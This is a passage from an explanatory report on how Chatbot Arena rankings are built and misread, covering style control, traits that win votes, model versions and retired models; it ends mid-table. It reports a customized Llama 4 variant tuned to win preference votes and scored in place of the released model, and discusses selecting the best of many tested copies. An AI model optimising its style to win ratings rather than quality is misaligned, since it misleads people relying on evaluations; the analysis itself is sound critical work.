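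One study proposes publishing a small set of rankings, and found that five could "cover" 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%. A ranking covers a vote if it predicted the result with enough confidence, and only one of the five has to do so. This test is generous because two confident rankings in opposite orders would cover every decisive vote, even if all the voters had flipped coins.

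Rankings by language fit the votes in each language better than the overall ranking did, but rankings by task did not improve the fit. Moondra and colleagues tested the rankings on the same votes used to fit them. Predicting new votes would have been good evidence of real differences. Some groups may have had as few as 50 votes, and a ranking with 52 adjustable scores can match 50 votes very closely by chance. Models surely differ in how well they write Arabic or Finnish, but these results don't show how much the ranking should change from one language to another.

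Dividing the votes by person makes the results even noisier. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and found that most of these personal rankings bore little relation to the overall one. Some of that must be chance. If someone casts 100 votes spread over 20 models, each model gets about ten battles and a margin of error of roughly ±215 points, so even a person with perfectly average tastes would get a ranking quite different from the overall one.

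Fradkin and colleagues used about 115,000 battles to estimate how widely tastes vary, rather than ranking models separately for each person, and then simulated users with those tastes. For 53% of the simulated users, the best model was different from the best model for the average user. Yet giving every user their own best model beat giving everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 55% of comparisons. Many users had a different favourite, but they usually didn't prefer it by much. The real differences between people may be smaller still, since the method treats every battle as if it came from a different person. Someone who wants a short answer on Monday and a long one on Tuesday can therefore be counted as two people with different tastes.

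An average is most justified when somebody has to pick one model for everyone, such as the default assistant for a whole company. It also uses all the votes, which matters because smaller samples lead to worse choices. When Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 10 to 100 Americans pick a model for the rest, the smaller groups were more likely to pick one that people rated poorly.

But an average can improve while a minority does worse. In the same exercise, groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the American sample as a whole slightly better than the models that representative groups chose, but suited non-white participants worse. No model was the favourite of most Americans in PRISM. Even the most popular one was chosen 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

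Separate rankings make sense when people can use different models and the groups differ by more than chance. To test for such a difference, an analyst should compare the gap between two models in one group with the gap in the other. If X leads Y by 20 ±15 points among younger voters and by 5 ±15 among older ones, the gaps differ by 15 ±21 points, which doesn't justify publishing two rankings. X's lead is statistically significant only among the younger voters, but that doesn't show that the groups differ.

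HUMAINE's method is a compromise that keeps each group's ranking close to the overall one unless the votes support a difference. Arena could do the same for languages, which it already records. For age or occupation, it would first have to ask voters, and those willing to answer might not be typical either.

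## What in an answer wins votes?

Arena records which answer a user preferred, but not why. Someone who chose the snowman program over the plan may have run it and enjoyed the game, or may just have been impressed by a screen full of code. To work out what voters reward, researchers compare winning and losing answers across thousands of battles. They started with features a computer can count and later used language models to look for subtler ones.

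### Holding length and formatting equal

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked surprisingly high on Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* traced part of this to the length and formatting of answers. It used *style control*, which estimates what the models' scores would be if their answers were equally long and had the same amount of formatting.

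The method first counts the tokens, headers, passages in bold and lists in each answer. For each of these four features, it then calculates the relative difference between answers A and B:

z = (count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

A difference of 20 tokens gives a z of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20, because one is then twice as long. LMSYS then put the four differences on a common scale. If it did this in the usual way, one unit is a standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers.

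The Bradley–Terry fit then includes the four differences as covariates and estimates an effect for each, along with the models' strengths. It needs the strengths because better models may also write longer answers. With them included, the length effect depends mainly on whether a model wins more often than usual when its answer is longer than usual compared with its opponent's.

LMSYS fitted the votes with all four features and again with only the three kinds of formatting. The table also gives its estimates in points on Arena's scale:

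| Feature | Effect with all four features | Effect with formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 (43 points) | not included |
| Lists | 0.031 (5 points) | 0.111 (19 points) |
| Headers | 0.024 (4 points) | 0.044 (8 points) |
| Bold text | 0.019 (3 points) | 0.056 (10 points) |

Length had by far the largest effect. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer than the other would win about 56% of the time. Lists appear to matter much more when length is left out of the analysis, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists, so the effect of length is attributed to them.

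The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Models could share a rank, which is why four of these started in 6th place. LMSYS listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts. The Claude models gained more clearly. On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

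When a ranking is adjusted for a feature of the answers, how far a model moves depends on how much voters reward that feature and how unusual the model's answers are in that respect. Length had the biggest effect on votes, but adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus by only two places. Adjusting for formatting alone raised it by eight, probably because Opus wrote answers of fairly ordinary length with very little formatting.

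### Tone and waiting time

On 22 April 2025 LMArena published an extended version that also adjusted for emoji and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena also reported how often each tone beat the others. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, including very negative answers, which beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes this last result to users who ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and reward a chatbot that plays along.

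These win rates exaggerate the effect of tone if cheerful models are also better in other ways. That is quite likely, since Arena noticed that recent models were more expressive than their predecessors. The fit that includes each model's strength is better evidence, and a positive tone had a strong effect in that fit too.

Voters may also respond to how long an answer takes to appear. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on head-to-head comparisons in the company's own chat app, where both answers appear as the models write them. Scale adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, and found that users preferred slower answers. Scale suggests that people take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought.

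Longer answers also won more often on Scale's site. The answer on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, but only 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. With all three adjustments, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat came first.

### From an option to the default

LMSYS first offered style control as a separate view of the ranking. It had become the default for ordinary chat by 26 August 2025, when Arena returned its ranking of models that can search the web to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The switch to default probably happened before July 2025, when the changelog begins, because the changelog has no entry for it. Arena made the exception for search because style affected search votes differently, and it wanted to study the differences first. It didn't say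 what they were. A cited web source may matter more than a tidy list to someone checking a fact, but this is a guess.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style effects in ordinary chat were fairly stable over time. The data released with it included token and formatting counts for style control, but the key fields it listed had no emoji counts or tone labels, so the standard adjustment at that time probably still covered only length and formatting.

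Arena now publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Anyone quoting a score needs to know which version it comes from. Without style control, a lead predicts how often users will choose the model, but with style control it predicts this only for battles in which the two answers have the same length and formatting.

Suppose model P leads model Q by 20 points with style control, but Q's answers are usually one unit longer. By LMSYS's estimate, the extra length is worth 43 points, which puts Q 23 points ahead without style control. People comparing the models' actual answers would choose Q about 53% of the time, even though P ranks higher with style control.

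### Is style part of the model?

Whether P or Q should rank higher depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a chatbot that customers will use unmodified should care that those customers prefer Q. Headings can make instructions easier to follow, and a friendly tone can make a tutor more pleasant to learn from. Both are part of the model's behavior, so they should count in the votes. The style-controlled score estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long, which may rarely happen with P and Q.

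But the style-controlled score may be more useful to a developer who plans to tell the model to answer in three sentences, because an instruction can change the model's style but can't supply missing knowledge. Some differences in style also have little to do with the model. Scale found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently format their answers when accessed through OpenAI's API. Scale showed users the raw text, and the models tended to rank lower. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth, but it returned to ninth when Scale also adjusted for length and loading time.

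Style and content also overlap, which is a harder problem. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better. A voter who prefers the answer for its reasoning will also appear to prefer length, so style control removes some of the credit for the reasoning.

Refusals could have the same effect. A refusal is often a sentence or two, while the competing answer may be several paragraphs long. If voters dislike refusals, the fit will count part of that dislike as a preference for longer answers. It will then lower the score of every model that writes long answers, including for answers to prompts that no model would refuse. LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a feature that researchers could add, but did not include them among its four features.

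Scale adjusts its rankings for loading time, and thinking models take longer to answer. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and the ordinary version from second to fourth. The adjustment removes a bias if users chose slow answers because they looked thoughtful, but if the extra thinking made the answers better, it removes part of the improvement in quality.

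An adjustment can also remove too little. The four original features don't include jokes, flattery or a confident manner. A model can still gain votes from these, so the adjusted score isn't a measure of substance. Comparing the rankings before and after the adjustment is more informative. If a model leads in both, length and formatting probably don't explain its lead. If the lead disappears after the adjustment, it came from length and formatting or from something that tends to accompany them.

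### Why Llama 3 won votes

Counting features such as headings tests only the features that researchers thought to count. A broader search began after Meta's Llama 3 70B rose quickly to the top of Arena's English ranking in April 2024, close to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, although both did better on standard tests. Its success prompted LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), which examined its battles with five leading models. Excluding ties, Llama won between 47.7% and 51.3% of its battles against each of them.

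LMSYS first looked for explanations other than the answers' style. Removing repeated prompts hardly changed the win rates. Giving every voter equal weight moved Llama's overall win rate only from 54.1% to 54.3%, so a few busy voters did not account for the result. The kind of prompt mattered much more. Llama won about 60% of votes on open-ended creative requests but did worse on mathematics and coding. Against the top three models, its win rate fell from around 50% on the easiest prompts to around 40% on the hardest.

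LMSYS then measured the tone of the answers. It counted an answer as excited if it contained an exclamation mark, and had GPT-3.5 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for positivity, friendliness and how conversational it was. Llama's answers generally scored higher than its opponents' on all four. To test whether this helped, LMSYS compared the battles Llama won with those it lost. All four traits were more common in the wins, but only slightly, especially positivity and friendliness.

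Tone may have mattered despite the small difference. If Llama was friendlier than its opponent in nearly every battle, its wins and losses would look alike in tone even if friendliness had helped throughout. A better test would need some unfriendly answers from Llama.

Two of the battles LMSYS published show how hard it is to explain a single vote. One user asked for an explanation of entropy using only words beginning with "a" or "t". Llama opened with "What an intriguing inquiry!" and beat GPT-4 Turbo, though both models broke the rule. Another user wanted the name for the idea that you are right until proven wrong. Llama again opened with an exclamation, but lost to Claude 3 Opus. Both models suggested the presumption of innocence, but Claude also offered the null hypothesis, the starting assumption that a scientist tries to disprove. That addition may have won the vote, or the user may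 have found Llama's enthusiasm tiresome.

### Searching for differences automatically

LMSYS chose its traits in advance. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had a language model look for them. They call such a trait a *vibe*, a scale on which people can see that two texts differ, such as formal to friendly.

GPT-4o compares two models' answers to a small batch of prompts and proposes scales on which they differ. After several batches, the method keeps the scales that come up most often. Two other language models then judge which answer in each new pair is higher on each scale. They judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The method drops scales on which the two judges rarely agree or the two chat models barely differ.

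The method then uses the remaining scales on pairs it hasn't seen to predict which model wrote which answer and which answer the user preferred. Next, GPT-4o looks at the pairs where the method misidentified the models and proposes scales that may be missing.

Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on Arena battles between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Llama's answers had more jokes, examples, bold and italics than its rivals' answers, and fewer comments on ethics. They also used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often. Voters tended to favour humour and emphasis and to reject comments on ethics, which could help explain Llama's high rank.

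The traits correctly identified the model 80% of the time but predicted the user's vote only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So two models can be easy to tell apart even if most of their differences have little influence on votes. A list of ten common traits that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the answers also predicted 61% of votes. The automatic search described Llama in more detail but did not predict votes any better.

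Voters rewarded different traits on different tasks. Humour and emotion were associated with wins on writing prompts but with losses on science, mathematics and coding, where careful reasoning mattered most. A single style adjustment for all prompts averages these opposite effects, so a model that uses humour only in stories, where users like it, may lose credit for it.

VibeCheck can also miss important differences. Dunlap and colleagues tested it on answers by people and by ChatGPT that 200 human readers had already compared. It identified most of the differences the readers had listed, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts. A language model can detect a cheerful tone from the text alone, but detecting an invented fact requires knowledge of the actual facts.

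One of their experiments dealt with this by using only mathematics questions that both models had answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still preferred GPT-4o to Llama 3.1 405B 76% of the time. Llama put even simple arithmetic under headings such as "Step 1", and over-explaining counted against it. This is good evidence that presentation can decide a comparison between two correct answers, although GPT-4o may have favoured its own answers.

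### What Arena's voters reward and punish

VibeCheck describes how one model differs from another. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for traits across whole collections of votes, regardless of which models wrote the answers. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where correctness may decide the vote.

Their method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* learns to describe these differences using 32 recurring features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to up to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature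 if the model's judgments don't match the autoencoder's values.

So far the method hasn't used the votes. In the last step, it estimates how the predicted win rate changes when an answer has more of a feature than its rival, after adjusting for the difference in word count. These are some of the results for Arena:

| Trait of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often it occurs |
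|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Claims it can generate images | −3 | 9% |
| Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

The effect of formatting looks much larger here than in LMSYS's analysis. One likely reason is that Movva and colleagues adjusted for length but not for the strength of the models. If the better models used more headings, the estimated effect of headings includes the effect of everything else those models did well. A company therefore could not expect to gain 19 points by adding headings to the same answers.

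Movva and colleagues found that refusing had a stronger effect on Arena votes than any other trait they identified. When they read the battles where this feature was strongest, they found models correctly declining harmful requests while their rivals often complied. Voters chose the rivals, which is less surprising given that the voters had made the requests themselves. By contrast, in HH-RLHF, a set of preferences Anthropic gathered from recruited workers, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points.

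Movva and colleagues tested how much this affected the ranking by reversing votes against such refusals and recalculating the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Because the researchers changed some votes, the new scores no longer reflect what Arena's users wanted, but they might be more relevant to a school choosing an assistant for its pupils.

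People in every collection the researchers studied tended to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Preferences about tone varied more between collections. Arena's voters liked jokes and informality, while PRISM's participants disliked informality. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found that Arena's voters, unlike people in other collections, had no clear preference for politeness or for answers that raised ethical considerations.

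Votes can reveal a preference for a feature only if the answers being compared differ in that feature. In *Feedback Forensics*, the use of bold and italics was relevant to 60% of general Arena comparisons but only 2% of those in PRISM, where the models had to keep their answers short. PRISM's participants may like bold text as much as Arena's voters do, but they had few chances to vote for it.

Movva and colleagues measured predictive power with AUC, the chance that a method rates the first answer as more likely to win in a battle it won than in a battle it lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Averaged over the collections, the traits scored 0.672, while a language model trained directly to predict the preferences scored 0.766. The traits therefore achieved about two-thirds of the trained model's improvement over guessing. Even the trained model was far from perfect,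 which suggests that much of what decides a vote is random, personal or invisible in the text.

### Why prediction is not enough

A trait can predict votes just because it often occurs alongside something else that voters like. Dunlap and colleagues point out that accurate answers may seem more engaging because they are clear and relevant. If voters cared only about accuracy but the judges labeled accurate answers as engaging, the analysis would still show that engaging answers win, even though making a wrong answer more engaging wouldn't win it more votes.

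The prompt can mislead in a similar way. In Community Alignment, a collection in which people compared answers written by a single model, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so people were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. The same people might have welcomed it if they had asked how to cut their energy use. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

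Some Community Alignment participants wrote down why they preferred an answer. The method did not use these explanations, so they provide a partial check on the traits it detected. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the roughly four traits detected in that pair, compared with 33% for four traits chosen at random from those not detected. The detected traits are therefore related to the reasons people give, though people aren't always good at explaining their own choices.

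An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could take an answer, make a second version with the same words but no headings or bold text, and randomly choose which version to enter in a battle against another model's answer. Any difference in win rate, beyond chance, would come from the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Length would be harder to test, because cutting a 400-word answer to 200 words usually means leaving something out. Researchers could add 200 words of padding instead, but that would show only how voters respond to padding.

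## Which version of a model was judged, and when?

A vote applies only to the exact version of the model that wrote the answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found three versions of ChatGPT-4o on Arena between January and March 2025, dated 20 November 2024, 29 January 2025 and 26 March 2025. OpenAI offered each in turn as "chatgpt-4o-latest", an *alias* for the newest version. Anyone who chose ChatGPT-4o in April because of its January results got a later version that January's voters had not seen.

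### What one name can cover

Dated names solve this problem only if readers copy the date with the score. On 2 March 2026, Arena renamed an older version of the image generator grok-imagine-image to "grok-imagine-image (20260207)" and gave the undated name to the latest version. A score copied from the undated entry in February therefore belongs to a different version from one copied in April.

A single snapshot can also run at several reasoning settings, which control how long the model works before it answers. Arena added grok-4-fast-reasoning to its text ranking on 4 December 2025, and the next day renamed the existing grok-4-fast entry to grok-4-fast-chat. Before the rename, a reader could easily have mistaken the chat version's score for the reasoning version's. In July 2026 Arena similarly renamed Kimi K3 to Kimi K3 (Max) in its ranking of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools).

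The company that runs the model matters too. Arena lists the image generator Seedream 4 separately for its developer, ByteDance, and the hosting service fal.ai because of hosting differences. In August 2026, Arena switched the scores of another image generator, Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, from fal.ai to the developer's own service. The name stayed the same, so the old and new scores may describe different set-ups. Chat models can also differ between hosts, such as when one host runs a compressed copy to save money.

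Most chat products also give the model a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user doesn't see. A company can change this prompt overnight without changing the model or its name. In August 2026 Willison quoted a notice in Claude's system prompt that Anthropic had suspended two of its models in June. Claude's training data ended before then, so the same snapshot could answer a question about the suspension only with the notice or a web search.

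For coding, a model usually works inside a *harness*, software that gives it files and tools and runs its commands. Arena's coding ranking has had separate entries for gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh with and without OpenAI's Codex harness. In September 2026 Arena reported a test of 21 combinations of models and harnesses, and found that the harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. A test that used a different harness than theirs could mislead developers choosing between two models on price.

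### The June votes for Claude Fable 5

On 12 July 2026, Arena limited claude-fable-5's scores in its code, vision, document and search rankings to votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason in the changelog, but the date is a strong clue to the reason.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released the model on 9 June. Three days later the US government applied export controls to it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July, and Arena (2026) announced the same day that Fable 5 was back in battles.

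Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests that might help a cyberattacker. In Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported that the model now scored 54.8% on Mercor's own software-engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Its results on other professional work were essentially unchanged, as one would expect if the classifier caused the drop.

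The most likely reason for Arena's restriction is therefore that the June votes applied to a service people could no longer use. Arena may instead have wanted to remove votes from before the public launch, but then the natural cutoff would have been 9 June. Arena's entry doesn't mention the text ranking, so the text score may still include votes from June. By early September that score was based on more than 27,000 votes, so a few days' votes in June probably made little difference.

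Even before the new classifier, some answers labeled Fable 5 came from Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Testers could either accept the older model's answer or count the task as a failure.

When Fable 5 doesn't answer a prompt, the choice between showing another model's answer and showing an error message can affect its rating by more than the gaps at the top of a ranking. Suppose Fable 5 would win 60% of its battles against some rival, and Opus 4.8 would win 50%. If Opus answers 8% of the prompts in Fable 5's place, Fable 5's recorded win rate is 59.2%, which lowers its rating by about 6 points. If users see an error message instead and always vote against it, the win rate falls to 55.2%, and the rating drops by about 34 points.

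### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In the launch announcement, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place, but the score was for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one people could download.

The ranking labelled the tested model "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but readers couldn't tell from that label how it differed from the public release. In a statement on 8 April, reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking. That version entered in 32nd place.

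Surge AI, a data company and harsh critic of Arena, gives an example in which the experimental version, asked for the time, avoided the question with several bulleted options, bold text and emoji. The version also dropped when LMArena adjusted for emoji and tone, which suggests that style accounted for part of its success.

The votes for the experimental version were good evidence about that version, but it was a mistake to use them to predict how the downloadable version would score. The fall to 32nd place does not show that Meta's tuning made the experimental version more capable, since voters may have just liked its style.

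After the episode, Arena said it would update its policies. A company can now offer an unreleased model openly in Direct mode and get a preliminary score immediately. The company must confirm in writing that this model is identical to the one it intends to release. It must also make the model generally available within two weeks of the score and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking pending a retest.

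Companies can also test models under code names, and Arena's policy doesn't mention a written confirmation for these. If the company later releases such a model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena's *Our Response*, a reply to Singh and colleagues, proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes for models tested alongside more than ten others, but the current policy gives no number. If the released version differs from the tested one and Arena pools the old and new votes, the new votes correct the score only gradually. With 3,000 votes from before the release and 2,000 from after it, 60% of the votes would still be about the tested version.

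Anyone can check a downloadable model by running it and comparing its answers with those in the published battles. A model that runs only on its maker's computers is harder to check. Singh and colleagues complained in 2025 that nothing guaranteed the leaderboard version matched the one the company sold.

### Prompts that change over time

Even when the version is certain, the votes on two models may come from different years and from people asking for different things. Singh and colleagues tracked the languages of Arena's prompts from April 2023 to January 2025 and found a large shift away from English, though their figures are inconsistent. They report in a chart caption that English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50%, but in the text that other languages rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, which would mean English fell from about 76% to 56.5%.

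The mix of prompt languages also changed unevenly. Russian grew from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, around the time Arena introduced a Chinese ranking, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025.

A change in the share of English prompts can reverse a close result, just as a change in the mix of tasks can. If one model wins 55% of English battles against another but only 40% of the rest, it wins 51.4% overall when English makes up 76% of prompts, but 48.5% when English makes up 56.5%.

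The tasks also changed. LMArena compared prompts from before and after 17 April 2025 and found substantially more coding and hard prompts in the later data, and fewer mathematics and creative writing prompts. The share of prompts tagged "instruction following" also fell sharply, but LMArena attributes this mainly to a change in the language model that assigns the tags.

LMArena's tests of the old and new taggers show how much a new tagger can do by itself. *Recall* is the share of genuine cases that a tagger finds, and *precision* is the share of its tags that are right. The share of prompts that receive a tag is therefore

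true share × recall / precision

For instruction following, recall divided by precision was 0.886/0.566 = 1.57 with the old tagger and 0.698/0.886 = 0.79 with the new one, so the tagged share would have halved even if users' requests had not changed. For hard prompts, the ratios are 0.63 and 0.76, so the new tagger would have raised their share by about a fifth. Some of the reported increase in hard prompts may therefore come from the change of tagger. That change probably doesn't explain the fall in creative writing, because the ratio there is the same for both taggers.

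### How retiring one model can reorder the rest

If every model stayed in battles throughout, prompts could change without biasing the ranking, because all models would face the same mixture of old and new prompts. But Arena retires models, for example when a newer one in the same series appears, and still uses their old battles to calculate current scores.

Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena, simulated how a model's departure could affect the ranking. They invented four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles were mostly about one task, and the next 1,000 shifted gradually to the other. They compared the final ranking when D left halfway through with the final ranking when all four models stayed.

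These are the win rates they assigned, with a tie counted as half a win:

| Pair | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 45% | A wins 60% |
| A against C | A wins 40% | A wins 60% |
| A against D | A wins 60% | A wins 80% |
| B against C | B wins 70% | B wins 60% |
| B against D | B wins 90% | B wins 20% |
| C against D | C wins 70% | C wins 10% |

D is weak at the first task but beats B and C easily at the second. A simpler version shows how its retirement affects the others. Suppose users ask only for the first task in the first period and only for the second task afterwards, each available pair fights 100 battles per period, and the results match the table exactly. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then gives these rankings:

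| Place | All four stay | D retires | D retires, all pairs count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | B | B |
| 2nd | B | A | A |
| 3rd | D | C | C |
| 4th | C | D | D |
| Gap between A and B | A leads by 9 points | B leads by 52 points | B leads by 75 points |

In the first period, B wins 90 of its 100 battles with D. If D stays, B loses 80 of the next 100. If D is retired, B avoids those losses, but its 90 wins still count towards its score. C benefits in the same way, while A goes without the 80 wins it would have had against D. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in their full simulation, which ranked B and C too high and A and D too low.

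Giving rarer battles more weight, as LMArena's July 2025 method does, makes this worse (last column). D's pairs have 100 battles each and the other pairs have 200, so weighting the pairs equally makes each of D's battles count twice as much as each of the others. D's battles all come from the first period, when D was losing, so B's misleading lead grows from 52 to 75 points.

Arena's claim that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased can hold only while every pair of models has some chance of being compared on current prompts. After D is retired, pairs that include it have no such chance, and reweighting can't make up for the missing votes.

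An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing models only over periods when they were all in battles. The first period alone gives the order B, C, A, D, which is a fair result for the prompts of that time. The second period gives A, B, C, with no rank for D. This method uses fewer votes for each comparison, and it doesn't show how D would do on today's prompts.

Arena could answer that question by keeping some older models in occasional battles. If D fought a tenth as many second-period battles as the others and each counted ten times, its scores would be right on average, though noisy. The weights must depend on the period as well as the pair, because simply adding D's few new battles to its many old ones would give the old prompts too much influence.

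The ranking with all four models, which Singh and colleagues call the true one, is an average over the whole history. On the second task alone, D would come second, ahead of B. Someone choosing a model for today's work would want that newer order, so even a site that never retired a model would need to separate recent votes from old ones.

The simulation shows that retiring models can change a ranking, but not how often this has happened on Arena. D's win rate against B rises from 10% to 80% between tasks, a much bigger reversal than those in Arena's own category rankings. But many models could be affected. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly but didn't address the simulation. It now keeps a public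 list of models that have left Battle Mode.

### Keeping the models connected

Retiring models can also break the chain of pairings that lets the Bradley–Terry model compare two models that were never paired directly. Suppose P and Q have been compared only with each other, and so have R and S. The votes determine the rating gap between P and Q and the gap between R and S. But adding 500 points to the ratings of both P and Q wouldn't change any predicted result, so the votes can't show whether P is better than R.

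One-sided results can also make the estimated gap between models infinite. If every newer model had won every battle against every older one, a larger gap between the two groups would always fit the votes better. The scores have a single finite solution only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

Singh and colleagues tested this with seven invented models whose true scores ran from 1000 to 1450. When any two could be paired, 2,000 battles recovered the correct order. When only certain pairs were allowed, the four weakest models were ranked incorrectly. The researchers call the second network of pairings "sparse or disconnected". More votes can fix a network that is only sparse, but a disconnected one needs battles between its separate groups.

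Comparing two models through a long chain of other models is much less precise than comparing them directly. With 400 votes between two evenly matched models, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about ±34 points. If the two are connected only through three other models, with 400 votes for each of the four links, the margin doubles to ±68 points, despite four times as many votes.

Arena adds new models while older ones are still in battles, which should keep the network of comparisons connected. Singh and colleagues show that retiring many models could disconnect it, but they don't show that this has happened. The practical danger is that comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 depends on a long chain of battles, each reflecting the prompts and voters of its time.

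### Three years of published scores

In April 2026 Arena released every ranking it had published since May 2023, with the date and category of each score. Over that time the average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500.

Taken literally, a 500-point gap means that today's leaders would win about 95% of their battles against the leaders of 2023. The history doesn't include individual votes, so we can't tell from it whether voters ever compared the two groups directly. It is still good evidence of progress, because newer models kept overtaking the leaders of their day in the votes, but the exact size of the rise is much less certain.

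LMArena says that holding the score of the old model Mixtral-8x7b constant makes scores from different periods comparable. This stops the whole scale from shifting up or down, but the gap between Mixtral and another model still depends on what people ask. Suppose a newer model leads Mixtral by 150 points on writing and 350 on code. If code grows from 20% to 40% of prompts and the rest are writing, the newer model's overall lead grows by about 34 points, although neither model has changed.

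Mixtral probably appeared in almost no battles by early 2025. It isn't among the public models that Singh and colleagues found in a sample of about 5,800 battles from January to March. Its position relative to newer models therefore depends mainly on old votes and on chains of comparisons through other models.

Changes in Arena's methods can also look like changes in the models. The history has separate tables for scores with and without style control, so a researcher can avoid mistaking the switch to style control for an improvement in the models. It has no such tables for the new vote filters or the reweighting of July 2025. To measure their effects, someone would have to apply both the old and the new method to the same votes.

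The history is more useful for checking complaints that a chatbot has got worse. Suppose the score of a "latest" alias falls by 20 points in a month. Its maker may have changed the model, but users may also have changed what they ask, or the model may be facing stronger rivals. Downloadable snapshots kept on the same host and settings can serve as a control. If snapshots that used to score about the same as the alias fall with it, a change in the prompts, voters or scoring method is the more likely cause. If only the alias falls, a change to the model becomes more likely, though users could still have moved towards tasks at which it was always weak.

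## Can a score rise without the model getting better?

Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of one model on Arena under ten code names. Their true scores are the same, but their measured scores differ a little because each copy gets different voters and opponents. If the company releases the copy that scored highest and keeps its score, that score will probably be too high, even if every battle was fair.

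The size of the error depends on the margins. A score's *standard error* is the typical size of its chance error, and a 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side. The highest of ten identical copies scores 1.54 standard errors too high on average. With margins of ±20 points that comes to about 16 points, and with margins of ±5 to about 4. This table gives the expected error, in points, for other numbers of copies:

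| Identical copies tested | ±20 (about 1,150 votes each) | ±12 (3,000 votes each) | ±5 (about 18,500 votes each) |
|---|---|---|---|
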